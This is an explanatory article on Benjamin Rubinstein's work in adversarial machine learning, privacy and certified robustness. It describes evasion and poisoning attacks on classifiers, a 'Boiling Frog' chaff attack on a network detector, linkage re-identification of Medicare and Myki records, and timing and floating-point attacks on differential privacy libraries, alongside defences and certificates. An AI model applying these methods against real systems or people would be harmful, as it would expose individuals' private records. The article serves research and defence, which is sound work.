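# Benjamin Rubinstein on attackers, privacy and provable guarantees in machine learning

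## Who Rubinstein is and why he starts from the attacker

Benjamin Rubinstein is a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne who studies how machine-learning systems behave when someone wants them to fail. He works on adversarial machine learning (attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against them), data privacy, and certified robustness (the search for proofs that certain attacks cannot succeed). Throughout this work, he holds that nobody can judge whether a learning system is secure without first saying which attacker it must withstand. He has argued this piecemeal in interviews, talks, policy submissions and co-written papers, and most of the technical results are joint work.

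Rubinstein finished his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010 and moved to Melbourne in 2013. He spent four years in the research divisions of Microsoft, Google, Intel and Yahoo!, then a short time at IBM Research Australia, according to *Professor Ben Rubinstein*, a profile he wrote for ACEMS, an Australian centre for mathematics and statistics. At Microsoft he built software for the Bing search engine and the Xbox 360 that identifies when two records describe the same thing. He is now Professor in AI Safety and Deputy Dean (Research), according to *Nominee Director Prof. Ben Rubinstein*, a profile from Building 4.0 CRC, a research body on whose board he sits.

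### Attacks and threat models

Many of the systems he studies are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new inputs, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. A poisoning attack alters the data from which the classifier learns. An evasion attack alters an input after training so that the classifier misclassifies it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, give the example of a face recogniser that correctly names photographs of two people, Adam and Lucas, but labels Adam's photograph as Lucas after changes that a human viewer cannot see.

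A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A spam filter may work well against a spammer who can only reword messages, but fail once the same spammer's messages get into its training data. Calling the filter "secure" is therefore incomplete without a threat model. A security claim also needs a security property, which is a precise statement that a successful attack would prove false. For an image classifier, one such property is that changing fewer than ten pixels never changes the label.

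### The argument of 2016

Rubinstein made his case to a general audience in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology (Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein*). He said that a learning system does well on data like the data it has already seen, but on anything else "there's no guarantee that it's going to work". That may be tolerable in ordinary use, because new inputs mostly resemble past ones. But an attacker chooses the inputs and has good reason to choose unfamiliar ones, so high accuracy on ordinary test data gives little assurance against attack. Han and Rubinstein trained one classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 4s with 99.5% accuracy, and their attack made it misread every digit they tried.

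He also told Kumar that an attacker can come from any angle and has to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed everywhere. He makes the same point about cyber security in general in University of Melbourne Magazine's *Cyber crime casts an evil net*, an interview from about the same time, where he says the attacker needs "one door to break down". The point applies fairly well to learning systems, though the attacker's success depends partly on what they know about the target. Han and Rubinstein tried attacking a digit classifier without access to it, by preparing the altered digits on a substitute model that they had trained on different data. Between 65% and 72% of the digits fooled the target, against 100% with full access. The lack of access made the attack less effective, but not nearly enough to reassure a defender who has to stop every attempt.

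His remaining complaint, as Kumar paraphrases it, was that the available methods were theoretical and required the security staff who do the testing to follow difficult mathematics. A researcher might redo the analysis for each new learning system, but staff would rarely have the time.

Rubinstein later co-wrote *Closer to the Machine*, a 2019 e-book on AI from the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner in Australia. The office's summary describes AI security as a "cat and mouse game" of vulnerabilities and fixes, which is close to the "arms race" in his magazine interview. The book has a chapter on data security, but the office doesn't say which of the eight authors wrote it, so the phrase may not be his.

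### The evaluation tool and what came of it

The interview accompanied a $98,532 grant that the Future of Life Institute had recommended for Rubinstein to build software that would attack an organisation's own learning system and report its weaknesses. "We're not giving you a new castle," he told Kumar; the software would look for holes in the existing walls. In his example, a user would supply a photograph and a face recognition program, and the tool would work out how to alter the photograph so that the program missed the person or mistook them for somebody else. Security staff could then retrain the program on what the tool had found. His group built a demonstration in which a learning system treated two faces as the same, though they look nothing alike to a person.

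The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), describes a plan to treat every attack as an optimisation problem. The software would search for a change to an input, or to the training data, that produced the error the attacker wanted. It would follow the slope of a mathematical objective in small steps, correcting any step that broke the limits on what the attacker could change. To answer the complaint about mathematics, it would use automatic differentiation, which computes such slopes directly from a program's code, so users would not have to derive them by hand for each new system.

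The University of Melbourne's page for the project, *Security Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, lists it as completed, with funding from 2015 to 2018. The page lists two publications and no software, although the grant record had listed usable software as a key output. This is only weak evidence that no software appeared, since a page of publications might not mention it. In one of the publications, Rubinstein, Tansu Alpcan and Christopher Leckie write about large-scale strategic games. The other is Rubinstein's paper with Han, formally published in 2018, which is directly relevant to the plan because it tests how far the slope-following method can be trusted.

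Take a classifier that gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$ and decides by whether the score is positive or negative. The attacker wants the smallest change $\delta$ that flips the decision:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \operatorname{sgn} f(x+\delta) \neq \operatorname{sgn} f(x)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_1$ is the total size of the changes over all the pixels of an image or all the features of an email. Gradient descent starts from an input with a positive score and repeats the step $x_{t+1} = x_t - \varepsilon_t \nabla f(x_t)$ until the score turns negative. Each step moves the input a short way in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Han and Rubinstein allowed 30 steps, since longer attacks left changes that a person would easily spot.

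They attacked a support vector machine, a classifier that scores an input by comparing it with selected training examples. In the version they used, a parameter $\gamma$ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. When $\gamma$ is large, wide regions of the score become almost flat, so the attack has no slope to follow and stalls or moves in the wrong direction. When the attacker tried to get 3s classified as 4s, the success rate fell from 100% at $\gamma = 0.01$ to 53.4% at $0.05$ and 5.3% at $0.5$. Accuracy stayed between 99.5% and 99.8%, so raising $\gamma$ looks like a defence that barely affects accuracy.

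It did not hold against a better attack. When a classifier chooses among ten digits, gradient descent can lower the scores of the current digit and its nearest rival together, so the ranking never changes. Han and Rubinstein followed the slope of the ratio between the two scores. The standard attack had succeeded about 24% of the time against ten-digit classifiers with $\gamma = 0.5$. The new one succeeded every time, both there and at every other value of $\gamma$ they tried from 0.01 to 10.

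The new attack also has limits. It depends on both scores being positive. On a set of US Postal Service digits where the rival's score was always negative, it reached 71.2%, compared with 38.2% for the standard attack. On another type of model, it did slightly worse than the standard attack. With only two classes, the ratio is constant and the method does not apply, so the apparent protection for the 3s and 4s has been neither refuted nor proven.

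The ten-digit result is a problem for the tool Rubinstein had in mind. Software that relied on plain gradient descent would have reported that three in four attacks failed, and would have missed a complete break. The failure of one attack doesn't rule out others succeeding. Rubinstein later pursued a stronger guarantee through certificates, which are proofs that an answer stays the same for every change up to a stated size.

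### Poisoning a network detector

Rubinstein was interested in attackers before the grant. While at Berkeley, he led *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a study of poisoning a detector that watches an internet backbone for denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline. The later paper *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* cites it as one of only three earlier studies of poisoning.

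The detector measured traffic on the links of Abilene, an American research network. It modeled normal traffic using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few directions in which data varies most, and raised an alarm when traffic strayed too far from that model. Because the model is built from the directions of greatest variation, an attacker can distort it by adding junk traffic, or chaff, along one route while the detector is learning. The chaff makes traffic on that route vary more, so the model treats that variation as normal, and a later flood along the same route looks normal too.

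The team assumed that the attacker could add traffic but could not delay or delete anyone else's, falsify the network's measurements, or exceed the capacity of the links. One version of the attacker knew nothing about current traffic, another could see only the link where the chaff went in, and a third knew all traffic on every link, including future traffic. The researchers admitted that nobody could know as much as the third attacker, but used that version to find the limits of the attack.

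*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which Rubinstein co-wrote, summarises the results. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of flooding attacks. An attacker who saw just the one link, and whose chaff raised average link traffic by only 10%, increased the miss rate to 28%, nearly eight times as high.

The detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding whatever it had flagged. In the "Boiling Frog" version, the attacker made the attack harder to notice by starting with a little chaff and increasing it weekly, so that each new model tolerated slightly more than the last. Weekly growth of 5% or 15% raised the miss rate substantially within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took much longer but was stealthier.

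The team's defence, ANTIDOTE, replaced variance with a measure of spread that a few extreme values cannot easily distort, and set the alarm threshold with similar caution. The same attacks then succeeded about half as often. ANTIDOTE performed somewhat worse on clean traffic, so whether to install it depends on how likely an attack seems.

### The 2011 taxonomy

Huang and colleagues turned cases like this one into a general scheme that classifies attacks by what the attacker can influence, what kind of harm results and how narrow the target is.

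| Question about the attack | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What can the attacker influence? | The training data (causative), or only the inputs to a finished model (exploratory) |
| What kind of violation results? | Harmful inputs get through (integrity); errors make the system unusable (availability); the model leaks confidential information (privacy) |
| How narrow is the target? | A few particular inputs (targeted), or any of a broad class (indiscriminate) |

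The network attack is causative, violates integrity and is targeted. An attack on the spam filter SpamBayes is also causative, but it violates availability and is indiscriminate. The attacker sends emails containing an entire dictionary, and the filter learns from them that ordinary words indicate spam. It then blocks legitimate mail until the user switches it off. The researchers defended the filter by training it with and without each suspect message and discarding any that noticeably hurt its accuracy. This caught every dictionary email. The filter's success rate on legitimate mail fell from 98% to 95%, while its success rate on spam rose from 80% to 87%.

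Researchers now mostly use "poisoning" and "evasion" instead of the scheme's terms "causative" and "exploratory". Both newer terms are keywords in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2019 draft from NIST, the American standards agency.

The paper also describes the contest as a game. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, then the attacker, who may know that choice, decides whether to corrupt the training data, the later inputs or both, and how. The errors are measured last. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, as cryptographers do. They also warn against assuming that the attacker knows everything, because the analysis then becomes too pessimistic to be useful. Fixing the threat model partly answers the worry that a defender must cover every point, because the defender then has to cover only what this attacker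 could do, which may be manageable.

Huang and colleagues report that, for a broad family of classifiers, an attacker who can only submit inputs and watch the decisions can find a nearly optimal evasion without reconstructing the model, in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the number of features. That could still be too many attempts against a spam filter that tracks hundreds of thousands of words, but a real spammer needs only a message that is good enough. In 2011, Huang and colleagues knew of no proven defence against evasion.

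The 2011 paper added privacy to the scheme, which Berkeley colleagues had first published in 2006 without Rubinstein. It counts as a privacy violation any attempt to probe a published model to learn about the people in its training data, or to plant records there to draw out information about the others. Rubinstein was already working on private learning by 2009, so he may have connected privacy with attacks on learning systems earlier, but this paper puts both in one framework. He and his co-authors favour differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. They examine it as they would a spam filter, by describing an attacker, in this case one who knows every record in the database except one and has unlimited computing power. With a strict enough limit and a restricted number of queries, that attacker will still very probably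 fail to learn the missing record.

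## Why he says de-identified data fails, and what he wants instead

De-identifying records about people means removing or masking names and other identifiers so that nobody can tell whom each record describes. Governments do this to publish detailed data for research without breaching privacy law. Rubinstein and his Melbourne colleagues Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague twice took de-identified data released by an Australian government body and re-identified some of the records, meaning they worked out whom those records described. Rubinstein thinks privacy management often lacks a stated threat model, which is routine in computer security.

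### The Medicare records

In August 2016, Australia's Department of Health put the medical billing histories of a tenth of the population online. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, put the number at about 2.9 million people. The data covered services billed to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, from 1984 to 2014, along with subsidised prescriptions. Some billing codes alone could reveal a patient's condition, such as those for drugs that only HIV patients take.

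According to OAIC's *MBS/PBS data publication* (2018), the federal privacy regulator's report on the release, the department had masked the data by encrypting the identity numbers of patients and doctors, giving only a year of birth, merging the states and territories into four regions, and removing patients over 100 and very rare services. It also shifted all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, up to 14 days either way.

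The encryption of the doctors' numbers failed first. The researchers read the department's description of the method, guessed the algorithm and reversed it. When they reported this in September, the department took the data down the same day, but people had already downloaded it about 1,500 times. The department could easily have fixed this flaw by giving each doctor a random number. Protecting the patients was harder because the researchers could find them without decrypting anything.

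They did it by linkage, which means taking facts about a person from elsewhere and looking for records that match. Teague, who ran all the sensitive queries, started with herself. The data contained 17,310 women with her year of birth. Of these, 59 had children in the same two years as she did, and 23 of those were in Victoria. None matched her children's exact birth dates, even allowing for the 14-day shift, so she was not in the sample, but those few facts would have singled her out if she had been.

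She then searched for public figures, using Wikipedia and news stories. Eighteen searches for mothers produced three unique matches, and 25 more, based on footballers' injuries and politicians' operations, produced another four. But a unique match in a 10% sample can be the wrong person, because the right one may be among the other 90%. Four of the seven matches depended on a single operation, so the researchers checked these against published counts of operations for the whole population. In the worst case, the chance of a mistake was between one half and nine tenths. The same counts helped expose a false match with a senator whose tuberculosis was public knowledge. Culnane and colleagues judged that three or four of the seven were probably right. This shows that the masking could fail, but not that a stranger could reliably find any patient they chose.

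Some organisations could identify far more patients than a stranger with a search engine could. Of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a yearly Medicare benefit total that nobody else in the sample shared. A health insurer that knew those totals could find its past customers in the data and read decades of their history.

Shifting the dates further would have reduced the problem only gradually. With dates shifted by up to 14 days, more than 55,000 mothers in the data were unique by their year of birth and the dates on which they gave birth. Doubling the shift still left 30,000 unique, and a 90-day shift left more than 9,000 while making the dates useless for many studies of pregnancy. Removing unusual people doesn't solve the problem either, because anyone is unusual once enough is known about them.

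The department first responded in 2016 that no patient information had been compromised, Lifehacker Australia reported. In 2018, the OAIC found that the department had breached three privacy principles, and accepted a legally enforceable undertaking from it to fix its processes. But the OAIC did not accept that the release contained patients' personal information. Under the Privacy Act, a person must be "reasonably identifiable", and the OAIC was not persuaded that the steps needed to identify patients were reasonable. The researchers had said that anyone with undergraduate computing skills could carry out those steps. The OAIC did concede that it may be impossible to de-identify data this detailed well enough for public release while keeping it useful.

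### The Myki travel records

In July 2018, Public Transport Victoria released data from Myki, the state's travel card, for a data science competition. Over the three years the data covered, passengers touched 15.1 million cards to readers 1.8 billion times. The agency had replaced the card numbers, but each card's trips were still linked to one another, with times accurate to the second.

*Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2019) describes how Rubinstein and Culnane found their own Myki cards in the de-identified data. Rubinstein took the time of one trip from his online Myki account and found 48 matching cards. Adding a second trip left only his own. Culnane went from 59 cards to one in the same way. He then looked for an acquaintance he had knowingly shared a tram with only once. Four cards had touched on alongside his. Two were concession cards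 and one was hardly ever used, so the fourth had to be the acquaintance's. An abusive former partner could use the same method to find out where someone now lives. The researchers also found a state MP's card by comparing its trips with 18 of his tweets about trains. The acquaintance and the MP both agreed to be named.

These matches are much more certain than the Medicare ones. The data covered most cards, while the Medicare data was only a one-tenth sample. The researchers could also check three of the four matches with the cardholders, two of whom were members of the research team.

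The Victorian regulator was harsher than its federal counterpart had been. In OVIC's *Disclosure of myki travel information* (2019), the deputy commissioner found that the transport agency had disclosed personal information unlawfully and failed to take reasonable steps to protect it, and issued a compliance notice. The agency maintained that the data was not personal information because it had replaced the card numbers. Replacing them did not prevent the attack, which never used the card numbers.

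### The re-identification bill

The federal government also responded to the Medicare affair by proposing to make re-identification a crime. The Attorney-General announced the plan in September 2016, and a bill followed in October. The bill set a penalty of up to two years in prison, put the burden of proof on the accused and applied retrospectively from the announcement. Rubinstein writes on his website that 14 of the 15 submissions to the parliamentary inquiry opposed it, including those from the Law Council of Australia and the Australian Bankers' Association. Half of the Senate committee nevertheless recommended passing the bill, and the committee's report called it necessary and proportionate.

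Teague, Culnane and Rubinstein argued against the ban on re-identification in *The Limitations of De-Identification*, a 2018 paper for the Victorian regulator, OVIC. They said that a ban is unnecessary if re-identification is impossible, and that if it is easy, the government and the people in the data need to find out. They had also argued in the Medicare study that an insurer could get round the ban by removing the names from a copy of its own files, matching the government records to that copy, noting what it learned, deleting the government data and only then restoring its customers' names.

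In *Data privacy*, the slides for a later talk, Rubinstein claims that the bill succeeded in stifling the disclosure of breaches even without passing. His own team is a partial counterexample, because it published its patient findings in December 2017, while the bill was still before parliament. But the team believed that federal privacy law did not cover state-based universities such as theirs, so the bill would have been a greater threat to researchers elsewhere.

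A narrower version of the idea returned in February 2023, as a proposal to consult on an offence of malicious re-identification, where someone intends to harm another person or gain an illegitimate benefit. The government agreed to the proposal that September. The offence was still a proposal when Rubinstein described it in 2024 or later, and it is unclear whether it had become law by late 2026.

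### A test for privacy frameworks

Rubinstein argues in the talk that people who manage privacy should borrow two tools from computer science, the threat model and the security property. He proposes endorsing a risk framework only if it states both or makes stating them the first step. As he puts it on one slide, "Can't achieve success without knowing what success looks like." Without both, nobody can tell whether a release has worked.

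Under an older privacy standard called k-anonymity, the publisher picks the attributes that an attacker is likely to know, such as age, gender and postcode, and makes sure that everyone shares their combination of these with at least $k-1$ other people. Most people in the Medicare sample were in groups of over 1,000 based on basic demographic details. But the researchers also knew about surgeries and childbirths, which the publisher hadn't expected an attacker to know. In a sense, k-anonymity does have a threat model, in which the attacker knows only the listed attributes. So stating a threat model isn't enough, and Rubinstein's test also needs somebody to ask whether the stated attacker is realistic.

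His main target is the Five Safes, a framework that began at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2002. Data holders use it to consider whether their people, projects, settings, data and outputs are safe. Agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK use it, and South Australia has written it into law. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, object that it sets no standard for what counts as safe. An organisation can declare its data safe even when anyone could re-identify it, and the framework gives no reason to prefer differential privacy or cryptography to weaker measures. It also treats risk as fixed at the time of release, although each newly published dataset may make linkage easier.

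Culnane and colleagues also dispute the claim that strength in one of the five safes can make up for weakness in another. They think the safes are more like a house of cards than the sliders on a graphic equaliser, which is the comparison advocates have used. If the person using the data is untrustworthy, a secure remote system doesn't help much, because they can photograph or record the screen. Nor does approving the project, because they wrote the project description. Several of the safes therefore depend on safe people, and vetting people is unreliable even in intelligence agencies.

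Bailie and Gong (2025) nonetheless make a reasonable case for the framework in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context*. They interpret it through contextual integrity, a theory for judging a flow of information by the norms of its setting. They match the theory's five elements (the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the conditions of transfer) to the five safes, and conclude that the framework gives statistical offices useful, specialised guidance on meeting those norms, but they also find ambiguities in it. They defend the framework's purpose more than they answer the complaint about attackers.

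The Myki case also offers some support. OVIC said one cause of that release was too much reliance on safe data at the expense of the other safes. Someone who had seriously considered the question about safe people might not have put the data on an open website.

### Differential privacy

Rubinstein's example of a definition that passes his test is differential privacy, the limit on each person's influence that he and his co-authors had favoured in 2011. To state it exactly, take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and a computation $M$ that includes some randomness. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $R$,

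$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets how far the probabilities can move, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0$, and some outcome has probability 0.50 without your record. Adding your record can raise that probability to at most $0.50 \times e^{0.1}$, or about 0.553, so anyone who sees the outcome learns very little about whether you were in the data.

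The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise to an answer. Suppose an attacker asks how many men of a certain age had a certain heart operation in Queensland in a given month, and already knows that nobody except possibly one former prime minister did. The true answer is 0 or 1, so publishing it without noise would reveal whether he had the operation. The Laplace mechanism adds noise $x$ with probability density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon |x|/\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one person can change the answer (here, 1). Changing the true answer by 1 then changes the probability of any published answer by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is what the definition requires.

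In his slides, Rubinstein uses much the same threat model as the 2011 paper, with an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows every record but one, so the publisher doesn't have to guess which outside facts an attacker might find. That guess is where the Medicare release went wrong. The inequality is the security property, and it's falsifiable. A single output that is possible with one dataset but impossible with the other would refute a claim of differential privacy with $\delta = 0$.

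Differential privacy makes answers less accurate. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise changes a simple count by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 100,000 but makes a count of 3 useless. Each further answer also weakens the guarantee, so ten such answers about the same people together guarantee only $\varepsilon = 1$. A publisher can choose a large $\varepsilon$ to get better accuracy, and the release will still be differentially private in name but will protect people much less.

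New South Wales accepted this trade-off when it released data from Opal, its own travel card. It published only the number of people touching on or off at each place in each 15-minute period, with noise added. Before publishing the data, it hired Rubinstein's team to examine the method. The team judged the protection sufficient but suggested a stronger version for future releases. Researchers can't use the Opal data to study journeys, because it doesn't let anyone follow a card from one trip to the next.

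Teague, Culnane and Rubinstein acknowledge in their paper for OVIC that differential privacy is not much use for research that needs detailed individual histories. For that research, they recommend secure facilities, vetted researchers and checks on results before they leave the facility. The Five Safes covers much the same controls, so Rubinstein's disagreement with its defenders is narrower than the "house of cards" language suggests. He would keep the controls but wants them designed against a stated attacker.

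### Attacks on systems with proofs

A proof of differential privacy applies to a mathematical procedure, but the program that carries it out may behave differently. In *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021), Rubinstein and his co-authors found two ways to exploit this difference.

The first uses the way computers store numbers. The proof assumes that noise can take any value, but a computer can represent only some values, and the gaps between them widen as the numbers get larger. The standard format is precise enough to separate 0.1234567890004 from its close neighbours, for instance, but cannot store 2000.1234567890004. An attacker who has narrowed the true answer down to two candidates can subtract each from the published answer and check whether the software could have generated the noise that remains. If only one candidate passes, that is the true answer. Ilya Mironov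 showed this for Laplace noise in 2011, and Jin and colleagues later extended it to Gaussian noise, which developers use when training machine-learning models privately.

They tested it on Opacus, Facebook's library for private training. The attacker saw the noisy updates from a batch of handwritten digits and had to say whether the batch contained a particular image. When that image showed a different digit from all the others, the attack was correct up to 92.56% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When it resembled the rest of the batch, the attack failed. Oddly, the attack worked better at stricter privacy settings, because these add larger noise and the computer has fewer values to represent it.

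One remedy is to use only whole-number noise, but this made the second attack possible. Some programs generate such noise by simulating coin tosses until one comes up heads, so larger noise takes longer to produce. Google's library used a different method with the same weakness. An attacker who timed a query for a total could estimate the size of the noise and work out which of two datasets had produced the answer. This succeeded 69.15% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$ and up to 99.65% at looser settings. The attacker has to measure differences of microseconds, and the attack works poorly when the software draws many noise values at once, as it does in training. The best defence is to make every run take the same time, which added 10.5% to the running time in one test.

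Jin and colleagues reported the flaws to the libraries' maintainers, and the Opacus developers proposed a fix for the first. The theorem still holds despite both attacks. The timing attacker can measure how long the software takes to run, which the original threat model left out, and the attack on number storage shows that the software never had the property its designers had proved. So a system can pass Rubinstein's test in theory and still fail in use. But because the definition is precise, the researchers could show that the software didn't meet it, which is harder to do with a claim that data is "safe".

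Proofs can also leave out something that matters. In *Hard to Forget* (2021), Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld attacked a method of machine unlearning, which removes the influence of someone's data from a trained model with less computation than training it again. The method's guarantee, modelled on differential privacy, is that the updated model is statistically almost indistinguishable from one retrained without the data. For each deletion, the method makes a quick, approximate correction and adds to a running upper bound on the accumulated error. When the bound passes a threshold, the system retrains from scratch, which takes about a thousand times as long as a quick correction.

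The attacker signs up as one or more users, contributes slightly altered data, and later asks the organisation to delete it. The attacker chooses the alterations to make the error limit grow as fast as possible. With a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, the system normally handled 132 deletions before it had to retrain, but only about 8 under attack. The model's accuracy barely changed, so the organisation would have had little warning. Across four datasets, the number of deletions between retrainings fell by 67% to 94%, and the attack worked about as well when the attacker prepared it on similar data without seeing the real training set.

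The privacy guarantee held throughout, because the system retrained whenever it needed to. But the attacker destroyed the saving in computation, which was the reason for using unlearning and which the proof didn't cover. Under the 2011 taxonomy, this was an attack on availability. A defender can make the model less sensitive to individual examples. In one setting, this raised the number of deletions under attack from about 8 to 512, but accuracy fell from about 95% to 92%.

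Marchant and colleagues tested only simple linear models, so the result may not hold for large neural networks. They suggested filtering out the altered examples, but expected this to be difficult because small changes are hard to detect and some unaltered examples also have a large influence. Three years later, *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) still listed the attack as a problem needing more study.

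## How certified robustness borrows from privacy, and what a certificate leaves out

The mathematics of differential privacy can also limit how much a classifier's answer changes when an attacker alters its input. The result is a certificate that holds for every change up to a size called the certified radius. The tool Rubinstein proposed in 2016 would have tested a system against known attacks, whereas a certificate also covers attacks within the radius that nobody has thought of yet. Rubinstein has co-developed several methods for producing certificates and co-written two papers critical of them.

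### From a privacy bound to a certificate

Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues connected certified robustness to privacy in 2019 with a method called PixelDP. They compared two images that differ by a small alteration, much as privacy researchers compare two datasets that differ in one record. Their classifier adds random noise as it processes an image, so it outputs each label with some probability. With enough noise, no alteration up to a certain size can raise or lower any label's probability by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

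Call the most likely label's probability $p_1$ and the runner-up's $p_2$. At worst, an attacker lowers the first to $e^{-\varepsilon}p_1$ and raises the second to $e^{\varepsilon}p_2$. The top label still wins if $e^{-\varepsilon}p_1 > e^{\varepsilon}p_2$, which is the same as

$$p_1 > e^{2\varepsilon}\, p_2$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and two labels have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, then $e^{2\varepsilon} \times 0.25 \approx 2.72 \times 0.25 = 0.68$. Since 0.75 is larger, no alteration of the permitted size can change the predicted label.

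This test is stricter than necessary, because it assumes both worst cases happen at once. A split of 0.70 to 0.30 fails it, since $2.72 \times 0.30$ is 0.82, which is more than 0.70. But the second label's probability could rise only to $0.30 \times e^{0.5}$, or about 0.495, so the first label would still win.

Later in 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a tighter bound for randomized smoothing, which means classifying many noisy copies of an input and taking the most common answer. When the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the certified radius is

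$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. Moving the input a distance $r$ can lower the first position and raise the second by at most $r/\sigma$ each. The formula gives the distance at which the two could meet. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.56$, or about 0.64. This is a Euclidean, or $\ell_2$, distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the certificate covers an attacker who changes one value by up to about 0.64, or many values by much less. Adding more noise increases $\sigma$ but also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers $p_1$.

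In practice, the defender has to estimate both probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, often thousands of them. To be cautious, the defender uses a low estimate for $p_1$ and a high one for $p_2$, and accepts a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

Certified robustness can also help protect privacy. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use certificates to protect the person who submits an input. If every input within the radius gets the same answer, someone who sees only the answer can't tell which of those inputs was submitted. They also tested smoothing against an attack that reconstructs typical faces from a face classifier's training data, and the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 4%.

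### Certificates against poisoning

The derivation also works when the "input" is a whole training set. Rubinstein co-wrote *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023), whose title echoes his 2009 defence. The paper uses the derivation to certify individual predictions against poisoning. The guarantee covers an attacker who knows the training data and the learning method, has unlimited computing power, and can add, delete or alter up to $r$ training examples. Earlier privacy-based certificates covered only a model's overall performance, so an attacker could still make the model misclassify one chosen input.

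Liu and colleagues train with a random sample of the data at each step and add noise to each update. This makes the finished model random, so a label's probability depends on how the possible models would classify the input. The privacy guarantee for one record must also be extended to $r$ records. The simplest way is to apply the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ once for each record, but the resulting guarantee soon becomes useless. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the top label would need more than seven times the runner-up's probability to withstand just two poisoned examples. Liu and colleagues derived a tighter bound that accounts for how often the random samples miss the poisoned examples. In tests on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, they reported certificates that covered more than twice as many poisoned examples as earlier methods.

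That result is no longer reliable, because Saxena and colleagues (2026) found an error in its bound, which they describe in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. One training example can shift an update by at most one unit, so $r$ examples together can shift it by up to $r$ units. The 2023 proof allowed for only one unit however many examples the attacker changed. In the corrected version, the effective noise is only $1/r$ as large, so the certified radii shrink. This error was in the proof itself, unlike the error in the privacy software described earlier, which incorrectly implemented a correct proof. The correction took about three years to appear.

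Saxena and colleagues also extend the approach to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and a later input. For example, an attacker might plant a small pattern in some training images and then add the same pattern to an image they want the model to misclassify. To certify against this, the defender needs to add noise both in training and at the time of use, and to combine the two guarantees. For each guarantee, Saxena and colleagues record the smallest $\delta$ that holds at each possible $\varepsilon$, then combine the two curves numerically, because a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ loses too much information.

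Their method also works with a simpler defence, which splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. With 100 parts, ten added or deleted examples can affect at most ten votes. They certified predictions on digits and small photographs against joint attacks. The defender still has to train many models to estimate the probabilities when training is noisy, and stronger guarantees can make the model less accurate.

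*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) lets the defender describe the attacker in more detail, with separate limits on how many training examples the attacker can corrupt, how far it can move each example's features and label, and how much it can change the input at test time. Several earlier certificates are special cases of this one. However, the attacker it covers is weaker in one respect than the one in *Enhancing the Antidote*, because it can alter training examples but can't add or delete them.

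### Certificates for text

Gaussian noise makes no sense for text, because a number can't be added to a word. Texts also vary in length, and an attacker may insert or delete words as well as replace them. The natural measure of change is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

Rubinstein's group smooths a text classifier by repeatedly deleting words at random and classifying what remains. Deletion alone protects against all three kinds of edit. Two texts that differ by a few edits still share most of their words, so random deletion often reduces both to the same fragment, and the classifier then gives both the same answer.

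The group's earlier methods deleted the same proportion of words from every text, although long texts can lose a larger share and remain recognisable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, make the deletion rate depend on length:

$$\psi(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words), $p_{\min}$ is the lowest deletion rate allowed, and $k$ is roughly the number of words to keep. If $p_{\min}$ is 90% and $k$ is 20, a 200-word text loses 90% of its words and a 1,000-word text loses 98%, so each keeps about 20. Varying the rate with length complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the rate. The certification procedure therefore checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions for increasing total numbers of edits, and stops at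 the first total where the answer might change.

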